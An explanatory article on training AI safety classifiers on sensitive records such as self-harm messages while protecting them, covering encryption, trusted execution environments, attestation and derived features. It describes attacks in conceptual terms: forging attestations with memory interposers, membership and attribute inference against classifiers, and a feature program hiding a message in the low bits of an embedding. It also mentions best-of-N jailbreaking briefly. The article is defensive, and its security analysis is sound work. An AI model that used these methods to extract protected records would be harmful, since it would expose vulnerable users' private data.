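# Using sensitive records to train AI safety systems without exposing them

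## Why do AI safety systems need sensitive records, and what counts as exposing them?

A safety classifier is a model that labels content or behaviour as harmful, risky or safe, so that an AI service can block it, flag it or route it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes one that scans conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner with helplines appears. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, a company can run several classifiers at once, each for a different type of harm.

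The most instructive examples for training classifiers are often records that few people should read, such as a confession of self-harm, a bank's internal traffic or evidence of child abuse. Here, a raw record is the original content, such as a message, an image or a prompt with its response, before anyone removes or summarises anything. Developers who want to learn from raw records without exposing them use cryptography, secure hardware and statistics. Each protects records from different people, and none blocks every way of learning something about a record.

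### How a safety classifier learns

Training starts with labelled examples, which are texts paired with the correct classification. The training program runs the classifier on a text, compares its score with the label, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its scores closer to the labels. After many thousands of examples, the classifier also produces usable scores for texts outside the training set.

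*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early classifier of this sort. The team drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal identifiers and scored the sample with their latest model. They then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. People labelled these texts under detailed written instructions, auditors checked the labels, and the team repeated the cycle with a better model. They needed this process because harmful content is rare, with self-harm appearing in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. In a later experiment, selecting texts this way raised the share of self-harm among the labelled texts from 0.09% to 1.85%.

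Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. Suppose a classifier catches 450 of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500, raising 9,995 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 4%. To improve one without greatly reducing the other, the classifier must distinguish a person in danger from a novelist or a nurse who uses the same words, and hard cases of both kinds occur in real conversations.

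A classifier can work on numbers computed from a text instead of the words themselves. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step classifier in Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The first step uses embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image. A separate model computes them, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists even when they share no words. This step errs on the side of flagging messages, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages and removes false alarms. An embedding is one kind of derived feature, which is anything a developer computes from a raw record and keeps in its place. Labels, scores and summaries are others.

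### Where invented examples fall short

Developers can also write examples themselves or generate them with a language model, which helps at the start. Markov and colleagues used texts from GPT-3 to start labelling when they had almost no self-harm data.

They later compared training sets by testing the resulting classifiers on real traffic. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. For self-harm, about 90,000 public examples gave a score of 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples gave 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled records from real traffic gave 0.621. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data, because the paper presents those 69,000 examples mainly as a way to reduce bias in detecting hate speech, and language models have improved greatly since. Real records also helped without labels.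 A training method that used 100,000 unlabelled records to adapt the classifier trained on public data raised its self-harm score to 0.281.

Newer models have not closed the gap between real and synthetic conversations about distress. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared real peer-support chats with synthetic and partly synthetic counselling dialogues. The most common emotions among help-seekers were neutrality, gratitude and hope in the real chats, and self-doubt, fear and anxiety in the synthetic ones. The researchers also measured how much a counsellor's emotional tone reveals about the help-seeker's next emotional state, and found 0.019 bits in real chats and 0.001 in synthetic ones. A prompt that explicitly asked for more responsiveness raised the synthetic figure only to 0.002. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, each closed less than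 15% of this gap. A survey, *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), likewise finds that synthetic dialogues follow a smoother course than real therapy.

Gong and colleagues trained no safety classifier on these dialogues, so it is only an inference, though a plausible one, that training on them would weaken detection. A classifier trained on distress that appears mainly as steady fear gets little training on people who say thank you, change the subject and mention hurting themselves in passing. Real users can be even less direct. One Ash user had set up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, although the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. That classifier had been trained on real usage, so real records don't guarantee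 detection, but a developer inventing examples would be unlikely to have thought of the code either.

The style of synthetic prompts can also cause problems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open safety classifier, warns that synthetic prompts tend to be too grammatical and too explicit, and that a classifier may learn these signs of synthetic text instead of the safety policy. To address this, the generator copies the length, tone and vocabulary of prompts from a stored pool that includes real prompts.

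Some misuse can't be recognized from any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. A developer could easily simulate that. Misuse of stolen credentials, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions, is harder to simulate because the thief's requests look odd only beside the customer's ordinary traffic, which is confidential. Worsening distress may also be visible only across several sessions. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, studied classifiers that take in a bundle of one user's conversations, and had to work around a shortage of long health conversations.

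Synthetic data is scarcest for some of the most serious cases, partly because language models may refuse to write examples of rare abuse. *YouthSafe* (2025), which built a classifier for risks to young people who chat with AI, set out to cover 91 types of risk. Synthetic dialogues made up most of its final dataset, but it could not generate any for 13 types. Some of the 13 do not occur in conversation. For others, such as an AI facilitating simulated child abuse, the language models consistently refused. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), which simulates difficult users of emotional-support chatbots, left out crisis scenarios on safety and ethical grounds.

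### Keys and encryption

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to scramble data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. Whoever holds the key can turn the ciphertext back into readable plaintext. The protection encryption gives therefore depends on who holds the key and on what is happening to the data at the time.

Encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who steals the disk, because the disk holds only ciphertext. *Encryption scenarios*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, notes that cloud companies typically manage the keys for the data they store, so encryption at rest does not stop them from reading it. A customer can encrypt files before uploading them and keep the key elsewhere, but then a service that needs to work on the content, such as a shared document editor or a safety classifier, has only ciphertext to work on.

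Encryption in transit protects data moving between two machines, as when a browser uses HTTPS. An eavesdropper sees ciphertext, although the ICO cautions that metadata (information about the communication rather than its content) may stay visible.

Encryption in use protects data while a program is processing it, when the data would ordinarily sit unencrypted in the machine's memory. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed to keep its memory unreadable even to the machine's operator. Before releasing a key to a TEE, the key's owner can require an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code running inside. Attoresi, in *Confidential computing*, a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists attacks that a TEE does not generally stop, including supply-chain tampering, sophisticated physical attacks,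 and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from traces such as timing or power consumption.

### One message, six stages

A fictional user, Ruth, writes to a chatbot: "I've started hurting myself again. Nobody on the night shift at Harrow Lane knows." The company that runs the chatbot (the provider) wants a better self-harm classifier and has decided that no employee should see messages like this one.

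1. Collected. Ruth's phone encrypts the message in transit. The provider's server decrypts it so that the chatbot can answer, then stores a copy encrypted at rest.
2. Decrypted. Some hours later an automated program obtains the key and decrypts the copy in a machine's memory. No screen displays it.
3. Turned into features. The program computes an embedding of 768 numbers, and a labelling model adds "self-harm, current, first person". The program then deletes the raw record.
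4. Stored. The embedding, the label, the date and a code for Ruth's account go into an encrypted database, which the provider's engineers can search.
5. Used in training. A training program goes through Ruth's features along with many thousands of others and shifts the classifier's weights, so that embeddings like hers score higher for self-harm.
6. Reflected in a deployed classifier. Months later a stranger types "it's back and I can't tell anyone at work", and a helpline banner appears. The weights contain no copy of Ruth's sentence, but they are slightly different from what they would have been without it.

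### Who could learn something

The relevant parties are an employee of the provider, an intruder who breaks into its systems, a court or government, the operator of the cloud machines, and a user who queries the finished classifier. The table shows what each could reach if the provider rents its machines, manages its own keys and uses no TEE.

| Stage | Employee | Intruder | Court or government | Cloud operator | User who queries |
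|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | Ciphertext, time, account; the message if able to alter the server's software | The message, from inside the running machine or with a stolen key | The message, if the provider can be made to decrypt it | The message, in memory while the chatbot answers; then ciphertext and metadata | Nothing |
| Decrypted | Nothing, unless able to alter the program | The message, from inside the running machine | The message, if an order arrives before deletion | The message, in memory | Nothing |
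| Turned into features | Nothing yet, with the same exception | The message and its features | The message or its features, depending on timing | The message and its features, in memory | Nothing |
| Stored | Embedding, label, account code | The same, with a stolen login or key | The same, for as long as they exist | Ciphertext; the features, in memory, during a search | Nothing |
| Used in training | Embedding, label, training logs | The same, plus the unfinished classifier | Training data and classifier | Features and weights, in memory | Nothing |
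| Deployed | Weights and scores | Weights, if copied | Classifier and any data still in storage | Weights, in memory | Scores or banners for texts they submit |

The entries in the employee column depend on who controls the program. An engineer who can change its code without review could make it write every plaintext message to a file, and the rule against reading messages would then depend on the engineer choosing to follow it.

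Running both the chatbot and the later program inside TEEs would change the cloud operator's column most, because the operator could not read the message while the programs processed it. TEEs would do little against a court, which can demand anything the provider has and can decrypt. Deletion gives limited protection against such demands. Anthropic's policy for its most capable models, for instance, is to delete conversations after 30 days, but it allows longer storage where the law requires it. If a court order came a month later in Ruth's case, the provider would no longer have her message, but it would still have a label identifying her account as belonging to someone who is harming herself.

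Users who query the classifier have the least access, but encryption cannot block their access because the classifier's purpose is to answer users.

### Three promises

A provider that tells Ruth her message is private might mean that staff cannot read it, that no system can read it, or that nobody can infer anything about it from what the provider keeps. These are separate promises, and only the first holds for her message.

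In the example, the promise that staff cannot read the record holds as long as the program stays as designed. No employee's login opens the plaintext, and by the fourth stage no plaintext remains. Real versions of this promise tend to have exceptions. Anthropic's policy allows a small set of approved reviewers to open conversations that its automated systems have flagged. Such an exception would especially affect people like Ruth, because her message is the kind a self-harm classifier should flag.

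It would be false to promise that no system can read the record. The chatbot read it when answering her, and the program read it again after decrypting the stored copy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would not change this, because the program inside would still be working on plaintext. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also distinguishes access by systems from access by people, because automated systems process customers' content while staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

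A system might promise that nothing about the record can be inferred from what is kept. Keeping the label breaks this promise because it records the most sensitive fact in the message. Even without the label, an engineer could run "I am hurting myself" through the same embedding model, find that the result is close to Ruth's stored numbers, and infer that she is hurting herself. Trying "I work nights" might reveal something about her job. This is attribute inference, which means deducing a fact about a person from derived features without reconstructing the record. An attempt to reconstruct the sentence itself is an inversion attack.

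The deployed classifier can also expose a record. Suppose a former partner once saw the message on Ruth's phone and wonders whether she ever sent it. He could submit the same words and study the classifier's scores to attempt membership inference, which means deducing whether a particular record was in the training set. Hughes and colleagues showed that such attacks can work on classifiers for emotional distress. A confident result would let him conclude, without seeing any stored files, that the message had reached the provider.

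## How are decryption, feature derivation and storage kept apart?

In Ruth's example, the provider relied on its engineers not to tamper with the program that decrypted her message. A stricter design divides the work among components run by different people, and the processor certifies which program is requesting a key. An engineer who wants to read the message then needs help from someone who controls another component.

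### The path of one record

These steps follow Ruth's message after the chatbot has answered it.

1. The server generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, for this message alone. It encrypts the message with the data key and puts the ciphertext in the record store.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key under a master key that never leaves the service. The server stores this "wrapped" key beside the ciphertext and erases the unwrapped copy.
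3. Some hours later the feature program starts inside a TEE. It creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt, and a matching private key, which decrypts and stays in the TEE. It sends the key service Ruth's wrapped key, the public key and an attestation.
4. The key service checks the attestation against a list of approved programs. If it finds a match, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the program's public key, so that only this running copy of the program can use it.
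5. The program decrypts the message in temporary memory, computes the embedding and the label, and erases the message and the data key. It writes nothing to disk.
6. An output gate, a small second program inside the TEE, compares the results with a fixed list of fields: an embedding of 768 numbers, one of twelve labels, the week and a random record number. It discards everything else, including free text and error messages.
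7. The features go to a separate store that training engineers can open. That store deletes them after a year, while the record store deletes the ciphertext and the wrapped key after a month.

Engineers call the first two steps envelope encryption. A stolen data key opens only one record, and the key service handles only 32-byte keys, never messages. The provider can replace the master key by rewrapping these short keys instead of re-encrypting every record. Destroying a record's data key effectively deletes that record, since the ciphertext can't be read without it. But backups may hold the wrapped key along with the ciphertext, so the provider may have to destroy the master key to make them unreadable. If it starts using a new master key each week, it can destroy an old one without losing newer records.

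The gate's list limits what the provider can do with the features later. In the earlier version of the example, the feature store held a code for Ruth's account. With a random record number in its place, engineers cannot look up her label by account, but the provider also cannot find and delete her features if she asks, or group her conversations to detect worsening distress.

The table shows what each component and each party can see while the design works as intended.

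| Component or party | Raw record | Keys | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot server | Plaintext, while answering | Data key, briefly | None |
| Record store and its administrator | Ciphertext, size, time | Wrapped data key | None |
| Key service | None | Master key; data keys, briefly | None |
| Feature program | Plaintext, briefly | Data key, briefly | All it computes |
| Output gate | None, unless the feature program passes it on | None | All it receives |
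| Feature store and training engineers | None | Key to the feature store | Listed fields |
| Key administrator | None | Edits the list of approved programs; cannot copy the master key | None |
| Author of the feature program | Invented test messages | None | Features of test messages |
| Operator of the TEE machines | Ciphertext, plus timing and patterns of memory use | Encrypted keys | Ciphertext |
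| Court or government | Plaintext, if it can make the provider approve a program that reveals it | The same | Listed fields |

No single employee in the table can see the message, but some could if they worked together. For example, the programmer could write a version that prints messages, and the key administrator could approve it.

### What attestation proves

When a TEE starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The processor signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer tied to that chip. The key service can check that the signature is genuine, that the hash is on its list, that the processor's own software is current, and that debugging is off.

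The key service must also check that it is talking to the machine that the report describes. Otherwise, an attacker between the two could forward a genuine report with their own public key attached, then decrypt whatever the key service sent back. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open design for running language models in TEEs that prevents this attack. The verifier hashes the program's public key together with a random number and includes the hash in the signed report. The recipient repeats the calculation and refuses to continue if the hashes differ.

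Other designs have handled this step less well. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that websites use. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and in every case an attacker could let the user's device verify a legitimate server and then divert its data to a malicious one. The weakness affects Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

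Even a perfect attestation only identifies the program. A program that copies Ruth's message into a log has a valid hash too, so somebody has to read the source code before approving it. They also have to confirm that this source code produces the program with that hash, which requires a reproducible build that gives the same result whoever compiles it. *OpenPcc* finds that Apple publishes the server software of its Private Cloud Compute for inspection, but not enough source code for outsiders to rebuild it.

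The amount of code to read may also grow. Intel has offered two kinds of TEE: SGX, which isolates part of one application, and TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX because customers find it easier to use. With TDX, a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system can also expose the record.

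Attestation also does not show that the outputs reveal little. Ruth's embedding would be just as vulnerable to attribute inference if a carefully reviewed program with no malicious code had computed it.

### Google's system releases only totals

Google has built a version of this design that avoids the problem by keeping no features of individual records. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones. The developers wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to themselves, without anyone at Google reading the transcripts.

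If a phone's owner has turned on "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them. Inside a TEE, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript a topic. A second program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds random noise, so that one person's data can't change the totals much. Google receives only the noisy totals.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system controls the keys through a key service that itself runs in a TEE. Before uploading, the phone checks that the key service's code appears in a public transparency log, which anyone can inspect and which is hard to alter unnoticed. The phone also attaches an access policy that lists the programs that may process the upload, their privacy settings and how many times they may use it. The policy must also be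 in the public log, so Google cannot secretly give one phone a looser policy than the others.

The key service sends keys only to programs listed in the policy attached to the upload. It also records which uploads the programs have used, because repeated totals over the same data would gradually reveal more about that data. It keeps the keys and this usage record in the same replicated memory, so an operator who tried to wipe the record by restarting the whole service would also destroy the keys.

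Data is deleted by erasing its key, which the key service does after the key's expiry date. A program cannot obtain an input's key if that key expires before the output's key, which prevents intermediate results from accidentally outliving the raw data. But the key service has no trustworthy clock and relies on the time that Google's machines report. If that time is far off, phones stop uploading, so Google has a reason to keep it accurate. Cheu and colleagues nevertheless call the deletion dates "best-effort" and say outsiders cannot verify them.

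They also acknowledge that the system assumes Google and the processor's manufacturer do not collude, and that it does not hide the length of the encrypted data, a program's running time or its pattern of memory use, all of which can reveal something about the content. The privacy guarantee is also narrower than the announcement suggests. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as protecting each user, but Cheu and colleagues apply it to each upload, which is equivalent only if each person uploads once.

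Google's access policy lets its developers change the language model's instructions at any time. This is safe because the counting program releases only noised totals, so no total depends much on any one upload, even if the instruction is "repeat the transcript". A provider that keeps an embedding and a label for every message lacks this protection. In Ruth's case, the key service would have to approve the instructions and the model's weights as well as the program, because a changed instruction could turn a harmless field into a copy of the message.

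Because this system releases only totals, it also cannot supply individual examples for a safety classifier, though it can help test one. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a language model inside the TEE grade another model's outputs on real data and releasing only the overall results. They also expect later versions to generate synthetic data.

### The Data Airlock brings code to the data

Researchers can train a classifier without seeing the examples if the training takes place behind the barrier. Researchers at Monash University did this with child sexual abuse material, which the law prevented the police from sharing with them. *The Data Airlock* (Rolan, Dalins and Wilson, 2022) describes the system, which they developed with a national police agency. Monash University's *Over-exposed* identifies the agency as the Australian Federal Police and gives a second motive, to spare officers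 and researchers from distressing images.

The system has three zones. In the public zone, researchers upload Python code through a web page. Police data scientists read the code and look for anything that could leak images, deliberately or by accident. If they approve it, they sign its hash on a separate computer, so an intruder in the system cannot find the signing key.

In the secure zone, an automated program checks the signature, creates single-use credentials and starts the code in a temporary, isolated environment. The credentials give the code access to images in the restricted zone. Police staff load images into that zone on site, and someone must enter a password when its storage starts up. When the job ends, the system disconnects the images and destroys the environment. Police staff then examine the trained model, the results and the logs before releasing them to the researchers.

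In this project, people took the place of the list of approved programs and the output gate in Ruth's example. They could recognise tricks that a fixed list would miss, but they were slow and could not detect some leaks. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a model's millions of weights whether it has memorised part of an image. The project could tolerate this risk because the models were for police use only and the police trusted the researchers not to pass them on.

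Because the researchers could not see the images, they could not find out why the model had misclassified one or notice that a label was wrong. Police staff had to prepare the data themselves and took the labels from earlier criminal investigations. The first version of the system ran only one job at a time. It also made the images available to the whole secure-zone server during a job, and Rolan and colleagues concede that an intruder there could in theory have faked a request for the images.

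In the United States, AI companies have few ways to work directly with child sexual abuse material. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) says that they would need to partner with law enforcement or a reporting hotline, and that hotlines can arrange limited, secure access for developers of detection tools. In some cases, companies may be allowed to compute embeddings from abuse material found on their own platforms and train on the embeddings.

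### What a TEE costs

The Data Airlock used no TEE because Rolan and colleagues judged the technology unready. One reason was that it could make data-science programs run ten or more times slower, though that objection has since weakened.

*OpenPcc* measured how much Llama-3 8B, a language model, slowed when the Intel processor and Nvidia H100 graphics processor running it were both in their protected modes. It compared this with the same service on the same hardware with protection off. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the time to the first token (a word or part of a word) rose by a median of 6.73%, and the speed of later tokens fell by a median of 3.78%.

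The largest slowdown, 28.9%, came with a single short prompt, when the model had little work to do and the fixed overhead of protection took up a larger share of the total time. With 64 long prompts at once, the time to the first token rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, less than 1%. Computing features for training is more like the second case, because no user is waiting and the program can process many records together. Obtaining an attestation took about two seconds, but one attestation can cover all requests for several minutes.

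### How the separation can fail

If the same team writes the feature program and edits the list of approved programs, it can approve a version that prints messages, and the attestation will still be genuine. Giving the list to a second team helps only if that team examines the code before approving it. Google's access policies offer stronger protection for data already collected, because nobody can add a program to a policy after the phone has attached it to the data. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents a design from TikTok that goes further by giving users control of the key to their stored data, so a provider would need a user's cooperation to train on it.

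The separation should extend to the hardware. *OpenPcc* requires that the company vouching for a machine be different from the company running the service. Apple's Private Cloud Compute fails this requirement because Apple both designs the chips and operates the service.

Debugging tools can bypass the output gate. When a program crashes, its error report may include the text it was processing, and many systems send such reports directly to engineers. TEEs also have a debug mode that lets the machine's operator read their memory, so the key service must refuse any machine with debugging on. The *OpenPcc* prototype has no remote login or command line for administrators. It also erases the intermediate values that a language model caches, because earlier research had reconstructed prompts from them. An engineer investigating why Ruth's message got the wrong label would have to rely on error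 codes, counts and invented test messages.

Each software update changes the feature program's hash, so the program cannot obtain keys until someone approves the new version. A team that updates its code every day will be tempted to approve versions automatically, which would let unreviewed code obtain keys. If the approved list still includes an old version with a known security hole, an intruder who controls the machine can start that version and request keys.

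The same choice arises with the processor's own software. The *OpenPcc* prototype accepts Intel machines whose status is "OutOfDate". This keeps a service running when Intel announces a flaw, but it also lets in machines that still have the flaw. For records like Ruth's, it would be safer to refuse those machines and accept the interruption.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because a user who disputes an automated decision may want a person to read the record that the system hides from people.

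An approved output field can also carry hidden data. Ruth's message has 82 characters, or 656 bits at eight bits each, and her embedding has 768 numbers. A malicious feature program could hide the entire message by altering only the last binary digit of each number. The altered embedding would pass the gate because its numbers would look ordinary, and it would work almost as well for training. A choice among twelve labels, by contrast, carries less than four bits. Rounding the embedding's numbers would reduce the room for hidden data but not eliminate it, so reviewers have to read the code that computes the embedding as carefully as the code that checks it.

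Statistics can leak in the same way. Cheu and colleagues' system limits how many categories one upload may count towards. It chooses this limit from the data, at about the 83rd percentile, the value that roughly 83 of every 100 uploads do not exceed. In their example, an attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload belongs only to the category "normal" or also to "embarrassing". The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads in one category and 17 in both. When all 100 are sorted by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd, so the limit is 1 if hers is only in "normal" and 2 if it is in both. The system therefore also adds noise when it estimates this limit.

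### Attacks on the hardware

The key service relies on the processor's signature when it releases keys, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly showed that someone with access to the machine could forge attestations or read protected memory.

The cheapest attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory. In Battering RAM, an attack announced in 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros and used it to extract data from protected Intel and AMD servers.

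Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, attacked newer servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They recorded encrypted data on its way to memory. Because the processor encrypts the same data in the same place identically each time, they could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them, including an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key they could sign reports for programs running outside any TEE. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. In Ruth's case, such a forged report would be enough to get her data key from the key service.

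In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) brought the cost of parts for such an attack down to $159. Their board makes the memory ignore selected changes, so the processor continues with old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, they could make their own program pass attestation as a trusted one. The attacker must control the server's software and have physical access to install the board, which takes minutes, but can do the rest remotely.

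Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. AMD planned no mitigation for Battering RAM or TEE.fail because its TEE does not claim to resist physical attacks, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope. Both companies took the same position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

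The companies had stated these limits in advance, but the limits matter a great deal to anyone who uses a TEE for protection from a cloud company, because that company owns the building. A TEE still greatly hinders a remote intruder or an employee who cannot enter the server room. But the record is only as safe as the building's physical security when the threat is a technician with access to the racks, or a government that can compel the operator to open them. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify that a machine is in a secure location, or accept only particular processors. In Ruth's case, the key service could keep a list of approved machines alongside its list of approved programs.

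Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirects traffic inside AMD processors so that the chip's security component treats its protections as set up when they are not. The attacker can then read and change protected memory and forge attestations. *Mior* (2026) achieves the same in a different way. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected machine has left in the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory. All three attacks target SEV-SNP, the AMD technology Google used for Recorder.

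AMD is treating Mior and SKYFALL as flaws to fix. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AMD's first updates were dated 12 August and that it planned to send server makers another for SKYFALL in November and another for Mior in December. Cloud companies then have to install the updates, so a key service that requires current software may have to reject machines for weeks.

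A hostile operator can also still use side channels, because which parts of memory a program uses, and when, may depend on the text it is processing. AMD's *SNPeek* and *TDXRay* respond to two research tools that record these patterns. AMD excludes these methods from the attacks it promises its TEE will prevent, and advises programmers to write code whose timing does not depend on secret data. That is practical for a short encryption routine but much harder for a language model.

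### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the processor, because it lets a machine compute on encrypted data and produce a result that only the key holder can decrypt. The feature program could compute Ruth's embedding without decrypting her message, so the provider could truthfully say that no system had read it during this step. But the chatbot would still have read it earlier, and someone other than the provider would have to hold the key.

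The obstacle to using homomorphic encryption is speed. *OpenPcc* cites THOR, a system that runs language models under homomorphic encryption on graphics processors and produces about 0.2 tokens per second. The TEE prototype produced 88 per second for a single request, about 440 times as many, though the two systems differ in other ways and the ratio is only a rough guide. No provider could process millions of messages at THOR's speed. Training under encryption is harder still. Rolan and colleagues noted in 2022 that most research on encrypted machine learning dealt with running trained models, often simplified ones.

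Secure multi-party computation divides data among several machines so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose two servers must add 7 and 5 without receiving either number, and every sum is reduced to its remainder after division by 100. One phone splits 7 into 63 and 44, which add up to 107 and leave 7. Another splits 5 into 20 and 85. Each server receives one part from each phone, and those parts look random on their own. The first server adds 63 and 20 to get 83, and the second adds 44 and 85 to get 129, which leaves 29. Adding the two results gives 112, which leaves 12, the correct sum.

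Addition is fast because each server can do its part alone. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *OpenPcc* describes one recent system, SPRINT, that combines this method with differential privacy but requires developers to retrain the model first. The servers could also recover the hidden numbers by pooling their data, so the method would not protect the data from a provider that ran both.

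Computing on encrypted data is already practical when the task is just adding numbers. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. The servers add the messages without decrypting them, and small groups of phones help decrypt a total with noise added. The calculation runs inside a TEE, but a broken TEE would not expose anyone's data because individual values are never decrypted there.

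Google plans to use the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone. Developers will learn how often its classifiers are right and can adjust the score that triggers a warning. They would still need individual examples to train a new classifier, and the system never releases those.

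## What is stored in place of the raw record, and who labels it?

A provider that wants to train a new classifier has to keep something about each record, even if it deletes the record. In Ruth's case it kept an embedding and a label. It could have kept less, such as a weekly count of worrying messages from her account, or more, such as a written summary. What it keeps determines which safety models it can train and which mistakes it can correct after it deletes her messages.

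### What each feature can train

| Derived feature | What the provider can train or run with it | What it can't do without the raw record |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity label | A model that predicts risk from an account's sequence of labels | Split a category or move its boundary |
| Counts over time | A detector of sudden changes in an account's behaviour | Count something new |
| Written summary | A text classifier that works on summaries | Recover details that the summary left out |
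| Image hash | A filter for copies of known images | Train a classifier for new images |
| Embedding | A small classifier that works on embeddings | Let a person relabel the record, or change the embedding model |
| Activations | A small classifier tied to the model that produced them | Let a person relabel the record, or change that model |

A label alone can't train a text classifier, because once the message is deleted, the classifier has no text to learn from. The provider has to pair the label with another feature, such as an embedding, or study sequences of labels to learn which patterns tend to come before a crisis.

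Request counts are useful for detecting misuse that shows up only in an account's pattern of activity. If a bank's account usually sends 200 requests a day and one night sends 5,000, someone may have stolen its credentials.

A summary such as "user discloses current self-harm and hides it from colleagues" can train an ordinary text classifier. A language model must then summarize every new message before the classifier can process it. The summary may also omit the indirect wording that makes distress hard to detect.

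For images, a provider can store a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint computed from the broad pattern of light and dark. Unlike the software hashes in an attestation, it changes little when someone resizes the picture. The provider can therefore use it to find copies of pictures that someone has already judged illegal, but it contains too little detail to train a classifier to recognize new ones.

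The differences matter most when a policy changes. Suppose the provider decides that people who are hiding their self-harm need a different response from people who have told someone. Ruth's message belongs in the first group, but her label, "self-harm, current, first person", doesn't show whether she has told anyone. A summary would show this only if the model that wrote it happened to include that detail.

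If the provider has stored embeddings, it can partly adapt to a change in labelling policy. It can collect a few hundred new examples, label them under the new policy, embed them with the same model and train a classifier on those embeddings. The classifier can then relabel the old records from their stored embeddings, but nobody can check the new labels by reading the messages. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports that in Google's work on unsafe advertisements, a change can, in the worst case, require retraining on a completely new data set.

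In Ruth's example, if the policy changes within the first month, before the provider deletes the ciphertext, the feature program can decrypt her message again and relabel it. During the remaining eleven months that the provider keeps her features, it can only guess how to update the label. Labels that record facts, such as "current" or "hidden from others", are more likely to stay valid after a policy change than verdicts such as "breaks rule 4", but each additional fact reveals more about her.

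### How much each feature could hold

Suppose Ruth writes again: "I stopped taking my tablets in March and my sister still doesn't know." The message has 70 characters, which take 560 bits at eight bits each.

A label that combines one of ten categories with one of four severities has 40 possible values, so it carries at most log2(40), or about 5.3 bits. An embedding of 1,536 32-bit numbers occupies 49,152 bits, about 88 times the size of the message. Activations can be larger still. If a model produces 4,096 16-bit numbers per token at one layer, the 16-token message yields 1,048,576 bits at that layer alone.

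These sizes are upper limits on leakage. Nobody can reconstruct a 70-character sentence from 5.3 bits, because a vast number of sentences share each label. The embedding has room for the entire message, so its size can't rule out reconstruction. Its size also doesn't show how much it leaks, since 1,536 random numbers would take up the same 49,152 bits and reveal nothing. Measuring that requires trying to reconstruct messages from real embeddings.

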